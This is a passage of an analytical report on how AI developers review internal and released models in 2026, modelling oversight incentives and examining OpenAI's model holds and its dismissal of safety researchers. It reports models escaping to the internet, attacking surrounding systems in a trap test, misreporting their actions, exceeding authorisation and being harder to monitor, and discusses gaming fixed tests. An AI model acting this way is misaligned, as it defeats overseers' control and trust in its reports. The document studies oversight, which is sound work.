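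Safety rules in other industries apply before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues found that rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, among other things, commonly include risk assessments and limits on who may handle the material inside an organisation. They also examined more than 20 existing and proposed AI laws in the US and EU. In most of them, "deploy" could be read to include more than a public or commercial release, so regulators may already have some authority over internal use, though courts may not read the laws that way.

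The proposed review body has two parts. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about which models staff may use and for what, and an Internal Deployment Team would help enforce those decisions through monitoring. Companies would also test a model for scheming and write a system card before using it internally. Separating the two bodies is useful because a board that meets once a month can't catch a model that escapes between meetings. However, the same company would appoint both, so they would face the same problems of authority and independence as release reviewers.

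Developers changed some of their rules in 2026. Anthropic's Risk Reports must now cover internal models that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model meets this description, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of what the model changes. The next Risk Report must then examine whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. These rules give outsiders information they would otherwise never get, but they don't prevent Anthropic from using a model before it publishes the discussion, and staff may already have been using it for weeks by then.

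OpenAI's changes apply at an earlier stage. In August it made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin reports that the monitoring checks every token, or piece of text, that the model processes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. On a \$100 million training run, that would be roughly \$20 million, which is a strong incentive to exempt models that seem harmless. The exemption depends on an estimate of the model's ability, which OpenAI misjudged before the breach. Monitoring every model that can run code or use tools would be safer, even if some of that money is wasted.

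OpenAI later proposed safety cases for training runs, and by November it required a safety review before a model moves between research, internal use and release. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company's embedded assessors will look first at training and internal use.

On 30 November OpenAI suggested going further by requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, according to RBC-Ukraine (2026). Developers would first have to show that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough. OpenAI is considering using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as an approximate measure of a model's intelligence. The company wants all leading developers to follow common rules so that careful ones don't lose business, the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause.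 The proposal isn't binding, though, and a developer may not learn that a model has crossed a threshold until after training it.

Internal review would matter even more if developers stopped releasing their best models. A model that nobody plans to release would never reach a release review, however capable it became. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future frontier models in-house. Neither company has announced such a policy for its next generation of models. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in the company doesn't eliminate the risk.

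Reviewing every internal experiment may be impractical because there are far more experiments than releases. If Kestrel's developer runs 2,000 experiments a year and each review takes one person a day, it would need about nine full-time reviewers, and most of the experiments would be harmless. The review body could instead approve kinds of experiment in advance, with fixed conditions such as working monitors and no live internet access. Researchers would need a separate review only to depart from those conditions.

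The review body should also assess Kestrel itself at a few points where its freedom increases sharply. These could be when it first gets tools that could reach other computers, when it becomes available to most employees, and when it starts to write code for training its successor. A refusal at any of these points would have to stop the work, just as a hold stops a release. Researchers will be tempted to describe a risky experiment as routine, just as product teams call a launch a preview, so auditors should compare a random sample of experiments with the conditions the review body approved.

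## How tighter control can backfire

A review body that gains power over Kestrel's release may get less help from the people who build and test the model. They decide how hard to look for problems and what to report, and they may search less and report less once the review body can overrule them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), describes one way this can happen.

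### Why checking can reduce effort

In their theory, staff and a superior choose between projects that look alike until somebody studies them. At Kestrel, the staff are the engineers and testers, and the superior is the review body. The projects might be launching now, launching with an extra filter, or retraining the model first.

Staff choose an effort $e$, at a cost to them of $g(e)$, and learn what every project is worth with probability $e$. Their superior also studies the projects and becomes informed with probability $E$. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she accepts what the staff propose, because she has no basis for choosing anything better. She always has formal authority, but the staff have real authority whenever they are informed and she isn't.

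Let $b$ be what staff gain when their favourite project goes ahead, and $\beta b$ what they gain on average from the superior's favourite. Their expected payoff is

$$E\beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g(e).$$

Staff stop adding effort when a little more would cost them as much as it brings in, which happens at

$$(1-E)\,b = g'(e).$$

The left side shrinks as $E$ grows, because what the staff learn affects the outcome only when the superior has learned nothing herself. So the better informed staff expect her to be, the less effort they make. Because $\beta$ has dropped out, effort falls even if the two sides want exactly the same thing.

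If the cost is $g(e) = e^2/2$, so that $g'(e) = e$, and $b = 0.8$, then effort is $e = 0.8(1-E)$, and the chance that at least one side is informed is $1-(1-E)(1-e)$.

| Chance that the superior is informed ($E$) | Staff effort ($e$) | Chance that someone is informed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.80 |

With light checking, the company knows less than it would with no checking. Checking leaves the company better off only if the superior is informed more than 75% of the time.

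The superior also cares whose favourite goes ahead. Suppose she values the staff's favourite at a share $\alpha$ of her own. Leaving aside her own effort, she can expect a share $E + (1-E)e\alpha$ of the best possible result. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, light checking ($E = 0.25$) lowers that share from 0.72 to 0.655. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it raises the share from 0.40 to 0.475. Light checking therefore backfires when engineers and reviewers want much the same thing, but still helps when the engineers are willing to launch a dangerous model.

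### How well the theory fits safety review

Aghion and Tirole's result depends on nobody knowing the right project in advance. They contrast this with monitoring, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes. In that case, closer checking makes people behave better. Gujarat's auditors, for example, reported more honestly when somebody repeated their measurements. Checking whether Kestrel refuses 90% of a set of requests is mostly monitoring.

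The theory fits the search for dangers that the targets don't cover better. A tester might notice that Kestrel behaves oddly when its logs are off and spend a week finding out why, even though no target requires it. Strict control could therefore improve compliance with stated targets but leave the company knowing less about other dangers.

The theory also assumes that any project staff would propose is better for the superior than doing nothing, so she approves their proposals even when she is uninformed. This fits release review badly, because a reviewer can refuse and wait. Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm the superior, she can withhold approval until staff show her evidence that their proposal isn't the harmful one. A safety case works the same way. Engineers who want to launch Kestrel have a reason to study it harder, because they can't launch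 without evidence. But reviewers must be able to check that evidence, or the engineers will put their effort into sounding convincing.

The basic version of the theory also assumes that staff don't respond to pay. Suppose the developer adds a penalty $p$ for staff whenever reviewers find a fault that the staff missed. The condition for effort becomes

$$(1-E)\,b + E\,p = g'(e).$$

If $p$ equals $b$, effort in the example stays at 0.8 however closely the reviewers check.

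### What a veto does to reporting

Staff who have found something must still decide whether to tell the reviewers. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who can share information that makes the superior's own study easier. If the superior becomes informed as a result, the subordinate gets $\beta b$ for certain instead of a chance $e$ of getting $b$, so sharing is worthwhile only if $\beta > e$. At an effort of $e = 0.6$, staff will share only if the superior's choice would give them more than 60% of what their own would. Staff who have the final say lose nothing by sharing.

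An engineer who wants to launch Kestrel gains very little from a hold, so $\beta$ is low. Letting reviewers make the final decision gives this engineer a reason to keep quiet.

In the earlier example of the four steps (finding, reporting, objecting and making the objection hold), the developer stopped 16.8% of bad releases. A perfect veto raises the chance of the last step from 0.5 to 1. If it also makes staff so wary that reporting halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the chance of stopping a bad release is

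$$0.7 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 \times 1 = 0.168,$$

exactly what it was before. If reporting falls only to 0.7, the developer stops 29%, so the veto is still a large improvement.

A veto could also increase reporting. People who expect nobody to act on a warning may not bother to give one, and when two OpenAI employees warned executives about monitoring, they were told about the release schedule. If reporting rose to 0.9, the developer would stop 38% of bad releases. The effect probably depends on who has the information. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch has more to fear from a strong reviewer than a tester with no stake in it does. No public figures show whether reporting at OpenAI rose or fell when the board's safety committee gained the power to halt releases.

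### Box-ticking and reliance on reviewers

Stricter review usually means more documents and more fixed tests, and staff can satisfy these without learning much. Suppose Kestrel's engineers know which 1,000 hacking requests the reviewers use. They could train the model on similar requests until it refuses 92% of the test set, but it might still refuse only 75% of requests it has never seen. Kestrel would then meet every formal requirement, while the reviewers would have a less accurate estimate of how the model behaves than if they had never announced the test.

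The evidence for box-ticking comes from outside AI. Gujarat's old audit system had plenty of formal rules, but its auditors still filed many false reports. US banks required to appoint risk officers did not become safer, perhaps because some appointed them only to satisfy the law, or because the officers tried to reduce risk but failed.

Paperwork can still help a tester who is under pressure to finish by Friday, because pointing to an empty field in a form is easier than arguing with a manager about how much testing is enough.

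Builders may also relax because they expect reviewers to catch their mistakes. This follows from the same equation, in which effort fell even when both sides wanted the same result. Say engineers catch 80% of serious faults when nobody checks their work. Reviewers who catch half of the remainder would cut the share that gets through from 20% to 10%. But if the engineers relax and catch only 60%, the share that gets through is

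$$(1-0.6)(1-0.5) = 0.20,$$

and the review has achieved nothing except moving the work to people who know Kestrel less well.

No direct evidence shows this happening at an AI developer, and it might not happen. A rejected model sets the engineers back by weeks, so a strict review also gives them a strong reason to catch faults early. They are more likely to rely on reviewers who quietly fix problems than on reviewers who send the model back.

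### Losing ground to a careless rival

A careful developer that reviews its models slowly may lose customers to a careless one. Suppose two developers each handle 50 million conversations a month. The careful one's model causes serious harm in 2 of every million, and its rival's in 5 of every million, which makes 350 cases altogether. A stricter review halves the careful developer's rate but delays its launches. If it keeps $s$ million of the 100 million conversations, the number of cases becomes

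$$s + 5(100 - s) = 500 - 4s.$$

This is below 350 when $s$ is above 37.5, so the stricter review reduces harm unless the careful developer loses more than a quarter of its use. A review that delays a launch by two weeks is unlikely to reduce use that much, but a long pause might.

Competition can also affect how companies design their models. Developers can often follow a model's reasoning because it writes out its steps, a property researchers call monitorability. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes efforts to build models that reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. If these models turned out to be more capable, a company whose review body prohibited them could fall behind its competitors. In a statement printed by Financial Express, OpenAI agreed with its critics that preserving monitorability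 requires a commitment from the whole industry.

It is reasonable for a company to worry that a safety rule will make it lose ground to competitors, but this worry can also become an excuse. The company profits from going ahead with a release, and outsiders can't see how many customers it would lose by following the rule.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and had publicly voiced alarm about AI in the weeks before. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

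According to Hindustan Times, the dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who was then at Redwood Research and had worked on METR's investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same hour.

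OpenAI said an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said there had been a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports the company's claim that the three broke its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved using Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

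Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had acted within the company's norms and had not been the source of the article. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal against less monitorable designs, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says OpenAI told her that the reason was her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT staff to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing.

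These accounts can't settle who is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or how, though it may have legal reasons for its silence. The researchers can't easily prove that they shared nothing, because some of the messages that might have shown it have disappeared. (Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.)

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to provide more detail by 13 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they wanted to know what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

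### Whether enforcing confidentiality weakens reporting

A rule against telling outsiders about model designs doesn't stop anyone from telling the Safety Advisory Group that a model is dangerous. It may even help reviewers get information, because if leaks were common, executives would probably show sensitive results to fewer people, including testers and reviewers. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's agreement to give METR's staff employee-like access excludes model architectures because of the high risk of leaks.

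Enforcement can still discourage permitted reports if staff can't tell what their colleagues did wrong. Suppose a tester at OpenAI has a vague worry about a new model. The tester thinks there is a 20% chance that the three really lost their jobs for their safety work and, if they did, a 5% chance of being dismissed for raising the worry. The overall risk of dismissal is then 1%, so if the job is worth \$5 million over the next few years, speaking up has an expected cost of \$50,000. Someone who was certain of a disaster would accept that, but someone with only a suspicion might not, and reviewers need to hear suspicions early.

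The effect on other staff therefore depends on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues reply that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies as the work went on. If OpenAI is right, other staff can stay safe by following the rules, but if the researchers are right, a cautious employee would avoid outside evaluators altogether and perhaps keep quiet inside the company too.

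Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is a second-hand account from someone in a dispute with the company, so it is weak evidence of how many people feel that way. OpenAI could provide better evidence by comparing the number of concerns staff raised before and after October, although the summer's incidents would also have affected those numbers.

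OpenAI's assurances are unlikely to remove the fear by themselves. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that the company would have expressed support for open debate whether or not it meant it, so staff need signals that are hard to fake. The company's history makes reassurance harder. In April 2024, it dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the leak allegation was a pretext for punishing him for taking security concerns to the board. Later that year, five senators asked about employee agreements that might have discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators (Whistleblower Network News, *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*).

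OpenAI's new embedded assessors may not hear much from frightened staff either. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

### Safeguards

Reviewers can protect staff initiative by saving their veto for severe risks. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which staff go ahead without prior approval. Their superior can stop them later, but doing so has large drawbacks, so she does it only when the decision is important enough. Waiting until after release would be reckless for a model like Kestrel, but the review body could still leave the model's tone and minor bugs to the product team and spend more time on dangerous abilities. In the theory, a superior with too many decisions to study approves whatever staff propose.

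A developer that gives its reviewers a veto should also measure how the veto affects reporting. It could plant 20 faults that testers are almost certain to notice and count how many reach the review body. If the number fell from 16 to 8 after the veto, the developer would have lost about as much as it had gained. Rewarding staff who report their own team's faults, and punishing only those who hide them, should help keep reporting up. OpenAI also has a source of warnings that doesn't depend on staff speaking up. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events before it. A replay is an easier test than a live run, because the engineers already know what happened.

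The reviewers could discourage box-ticking by testing Kestrel on requests its engineers have never seen, and by dropping any form that nobody has used in a decision for a year. To reduce reliance, they could send faulty models back for repair and record the serious faults that the engineers missed. That record should count in the managers' performance reviews. Faults that engineers find and report themselves should count in their favour, or they would have a reason to hide problems.

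A developer can't solve the problem of careless rivals alone. Common rules would help most, but companies and governments have to agree on them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes instead that staff at rival companies organise and jointly refuse to build models that are harder to monitor. It argues that such agreements between workers attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between companies, and that AI researchers are too hard to replace for a company to dismiss dozens at once. OpenAI's dismissal of three prominent researchers suggests that being hard to replace protects a large group better than a small one. The plan would fail if staff at one leading company refused to join.

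Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear confidentiality rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules should state which topics staff may discuss, with whom and on which apps, and who can approve exceptions. If the company dismisses someone for breaking the rules, it should give that person the reasons in writing.

The board's safety committee should also examine the evidence before the company dismisses anyone who works on safety. If further leaks were a risk, the company could cut off the person's access immediately and decide about their job once the committee had finished. The committee wouldn't have to publish its findings, but remaining staff would know that someone outside management had checked whether the stated reason was true.

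## OpenAI's decisions to hold back models in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI paused training twice, released two models with restrictions and cancelled the release of a third. These decisions are the closest thing to a public test of whether internal review changes releases, because OpenAI disclosed what it held back, when, and some of its reasons.

| Date | Decision | Condition in force | Evidence OpenAI cited | Who announced it |
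|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pause work on Astra that falls short of new security controls | The framework's rules for models at Critical | Tests and expert judgment could not rule out Critical cyber ability | OpenAI, in a company post |
| 18 August | Disclose a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and keep the largest run on hold | The same rules, plus new security requirements for research | The Hugging Face breach and the early Astra results | OpenAI, in a company post |
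| 1–3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra, with its strongest cyber functions limited to testers | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Astra had reached Critical, but its safeguards had improved | OpenAI, and its vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese |
| Late September | Stop training and evaluating the most capable models for 11 days | The security requirements from August | A model in training reached the internet | OpenAI |
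| 28 September | Cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A "bar" for alignment, with no figure given | Worse results on honesty and on staying within its authorisation | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |
| 5 November | Release GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted customers | The same as for GPT-6 Astra | The model is at Critical | OpenAI |

OpenAI doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September. Press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra credit Jain and the researchers who raised concerns during testing. In November, OpenAI said in a general account of its reviews that the two bodies may review or oversee such decisions, but it didn't credit them with any of these holds.

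That silence is only weak evidence that the review bodies played no part. The public learned of the committee's two earlier requests for delay only because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court. The committee may have demanded every hold in the table or heard about them afterwards.

### The August pauses

OpenAI slowed down in August for two reasons, only one of which was a stated safety target. The first was the July breach. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the breach the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the research workloads one by one to decide which could resume. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was part of this response.

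The second reason was Astra's test results. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

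The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. During the pause, OpenAI continued work on Astra that met the new controls, as well as some smaller training runs. This could be defended as compliance because OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, or because it listed new safeguards on the day it announced the pause. On a stricter reading, a company that can't rule out that a model is Critical should stop all development until it has worked out the full set of safeguards.

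Either way, OpenAI was more cautious than it had been in February, when it argued that the safeguards against misalignment didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex. This time it monitored Astra for misaligned actions in all its agentic uses, including training and evaluation.

OpenAI lifted the pauses gradually. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs paused.

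### GPT-6 Astra and the rules for a Critical model

On 1 September OpenAI announced both that Astra was at Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, so outsiders never saw a period when Astra was officially at Critical but not ready. They can't tell how close the decision was or whether anyone argued for waiting longer.

The classification seems well supported. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

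For a model this capable, OpenAI says its safeguards must deal with two dangers, during development as well as after release. One is a malicious user. The other is the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes controls on internal use that match the second danger:

- Encryption and tighter access controls protect saved copies of the model.
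- Monitoring covers every use of Astra with tools, and alerts people who can stop the work.
- The model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, and then goes through a period of restricted use.

The evidence on the second danger is more mixed. OpenAI built a trap from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it couldn't solve its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the preceding model, tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which makes it less reassuring when tests detect little or no misbehaviour.

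On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that not observing failures doesn't show the model is reliable across settings. It also clarified how the trap test related to Astra's training. The people who approved the release may have already known about these limits, but customers who read the card on release day had a less complete account.

Astra's release was also wider than "restricted" suggests. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers due to follow within days. OpenAI placed a more lasting restriction on advanced cybersecurity work, initially limiting it to a small group of testers. OpenAI announced the slowdown 27 days before the release, but without the original launch date, outsiders can't tell how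 many of those days were due to the delay.

Astra's release probably followed the April 2025 framework, mainly because that framework lets OpenAI judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. The 2023 version would have been a harder test. It set separate thresholds for release and further training, which thezvi welcomed at the time in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Astra might have stayed within the 2023 version's "medium" limit for release, but OpenAI would have had to publish a specific rating that others could dispute.

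### The second training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reports. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*).

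This is the clearest case of OpenAI stopping because of a condition it had already published. In August it said it was designing its network controls so that a single compromised workload could not reach the internet without authorisation. A month later a model reached the internet, and the company stopped. The condition governed research, so the case is only indirect evidence about releases.

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't one of the models whose training had stopped, according to the interview with Jain that thezvi quotes. Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

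Jain also said that a model that stops at every obstacle is safe but lazy, while a persistent one is more useful but more likely to exceed its authority. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up an improvement by withholding it.

The target that GPT-6.1 Astra missed is unclear. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", but she gave no figure for that bar in the statements that CBS News and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* printed. The framework's condition concerns severe harm, and OpenAI didn't claim that the model would have caused any. The bar might have been the sensible rule that a new model should be no worse than the last one. If so, either OpenAI counts only some kinds of regression or it became stricter within a month, because it released GPT-6 Astra even though that model was worse than its predecessor on monitorability.

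According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the "normal course" of business and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. If he is right, the hold was closer to ordinary quality control than to enforcing the framework. The two overlap, though, because a model that misreports its own actions is a bad product and also dangerous.

OpenAI reviewed the two models within four weeks under the same written framework, but treated them differently. This suggests that test results can influence the decision and that the review isn't a formality. The evidence would be stronger if the models had been equally valuable to release.

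Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also left much of the danger in place. ITPro points out that the incidents with OpenAI's agents had mostly happened during internal evaluations, not customer use, and that the company didn't say whether it would keep testing the model internally. OpenAI hoped to train future models from the same base model. Its legal framework also covers some internal use where a model might circumvent oversight, so cancelling the release wouldn't necessarily end the company's obligations.

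### What changed inside OpenAI

OpenAI strengthened several parts of its internal control during these months, mostly those for finding problems. Before the breach, it had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training runs and models that staff were using. In August it extended monitoring to every tool-use evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The September incident was an early live test of the monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the model within 15 minutes and that a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. In July, according to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI didn't know it had lost control of its agents until the victim, Hugging Face, told it days after the attack. The September detection was much better,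 but one quick detection doesn't establish how often the monitors miss something.

OpenAI required GPT-6.1 Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it internally. This requirement changes who has authority as well as what information is available. Anyone who wants to go ahead has to produce a passing result or get the rule changed, and reviewers don't have to speak up to stop them. OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs on the same day that it announced its decision on Astra. It had published rules for disclosing incidents on 16 September, in which it promised to err towards transparency, as reported in Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

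Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

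Christiano could help the committee contest management's technical claims, which its part-time directors have trouble doing. A director who has spent years on alignment is more likely to notice a harmless-looking gap in a test result or to know which further test to request. He joined too late to influence the August pauses or the release of GPT-6 Astra. He had been on the committee for 19 days when OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so he could have influenced it, but nobody has publicly reported that he did.

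He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining. By that standard, his appointment is not evidence that OpenAI makes better decisions until outsiders can check those decisions.

### Other explanations for the holds

The committee's formal authority can't explain the timing of the holds. The committee could already halt releases in 2025, and its powers didn't change in the summer of 2026. Those powers may have contributed, since executives who know the committee could stop GPT-6.1 Astra have a reason to withdraw it first. But something else must have changed to make several holds come so close together.

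In the earlier example, a chief executive who could ignore the reviewers' advice released the model because a delay would have cost \$40 million and the expected loss from a release was only \$30 million. If a recent accident raised the executive's estimate of the chance that the reviewers are right from 10% to 15%, the expected loss would rise to \$45 million, and the executive would wait. The executive would also wait if the estimate stayed at 10% but another new product cut the cost of delay to \$25 million. In both cases, the reviewers would appear to have become powerful, although they could still only advise.

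**The July breach** is the best-supported of these causes because OpenAI gave it as a reason for the August pauses. According to Free Press Journal, the company said its new measures were not solely a response to the breach. Astra's test results were a separate reason, and they would have triggered the rules for Critical models even without the breach.

The breach may also have contributed to the hold by improving the review. OpenAI learned from the breach that it needed to test whether models stay within their authorisation, and GPT-6.1 Astra then did badly when tested for this. A year earlier, researchers might not have had a result to object to. On this account, neither the breach nor the better review can be credited with the hold alone.

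**Political and legal pressure** is a more plausible explanation for the GPT-6.1 Astra decision than for the August pauses. California opened its formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, The Vanguard USA reports. That was after the August pauses but could have influenced the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The state sued on 16 November, too late to have caused any of the holds, although OpenAI's lawyers might have expected the lawsuit. OpenAI announced the GPT-6.1 Astra decision one day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, and it may well have wanted good news about its caution before the meeting. But Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, so the meeting wasn't an obvious reason to give up a product.

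OpenAI's staff were another source of pressure. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the August pause a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it. Several senior people had recently gone, including the head of safety systems and a former leader of its safety teams. In 2023 employees had undone the board's decision by threatening to quit. Fear of losing staff could also have made executives more willing to accept a hold in 2026. If so, safety staff had authority that doesn't appear in any procedure.

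**Having less to lose by waiting** would explain why OpenAI could drop GPT-6.1 Astra in particular. Its predecessor was less than a month old. OpenAI had launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company also had other things to present at its annual developer conference the day after the decision. That day, it added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the existing GPT-6 Astra.

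OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and thezvi thought that withholding it left its rival Anthropic in a strong position with Claude Opus 5.5. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since said that its pause in training and evaluation also hurt it competitively.

A shortage of computing power, a less flattering explanation, seems unlikely to have been OpenAI's main reason for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. Siddiqui (2026) did report on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its \$200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and a company short of computing power has less to gain from another popular model. But OpenAI went on to launch Sol and Luna, and always-on agents do not save computing power.

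Because so many causes pushed in the same direction, the holds say little about how much the review itself contributed. Suppose someone begins by thinking it equally likely that OpenAI's review has a strong influence on releases or hardly any. In an autumn like that of 2026, the chance of a hold might be 0.8 with an influential review and 0.6 without one. Seeing a hold should then raise the probability of an influential review from 50% to

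$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.6} \approx 57\%.$$

In a year when executives had few other reasons to delay a release, the two chances might be 0.5 and 0.1, and a hold would raise the probability to 83%. These numbers are invented, but a hold is much better evidence in such a year.

### Similar holds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to approved organisations in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and most of the political pressure. The events of that summer didn't cause this hold, so a developer can evidently hold back a model without a recent public disaster of that kind.

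Anthropic's review structure also differed from OpenAI's. Its Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive approve risk assessments together, whereas OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. Yet both companies offer the public a version with strong cyber safeguards and give a small group of defenders something less restricted.

OpenAI followed this pattern with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. OpenAI released it to a few vetted customers first and planned to add other approved customers within weeks. So far, both companies have responded to dangerous cyber abilities by restricting who can use a model rather than withholding it from everyone.

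This similarity suggests that the models' abilities influenced the decisions at least as much as the design of the review did. Limited access also makes commercial sense because security firms will pay for such a model, its developer can learn from how they use it, and the publicity is good. ITPro and many other outlets still mention OpenAI's 2019 statement that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full.

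Meta's case adds less evidence. In September 2026, ETV Bharat reported Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He also implied that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. Without knowing which target the model missed, if any, what the tests found or how long the delay lasted, outsiders can't tell whether Meta's leadership enforced a rule or the model was simply late.

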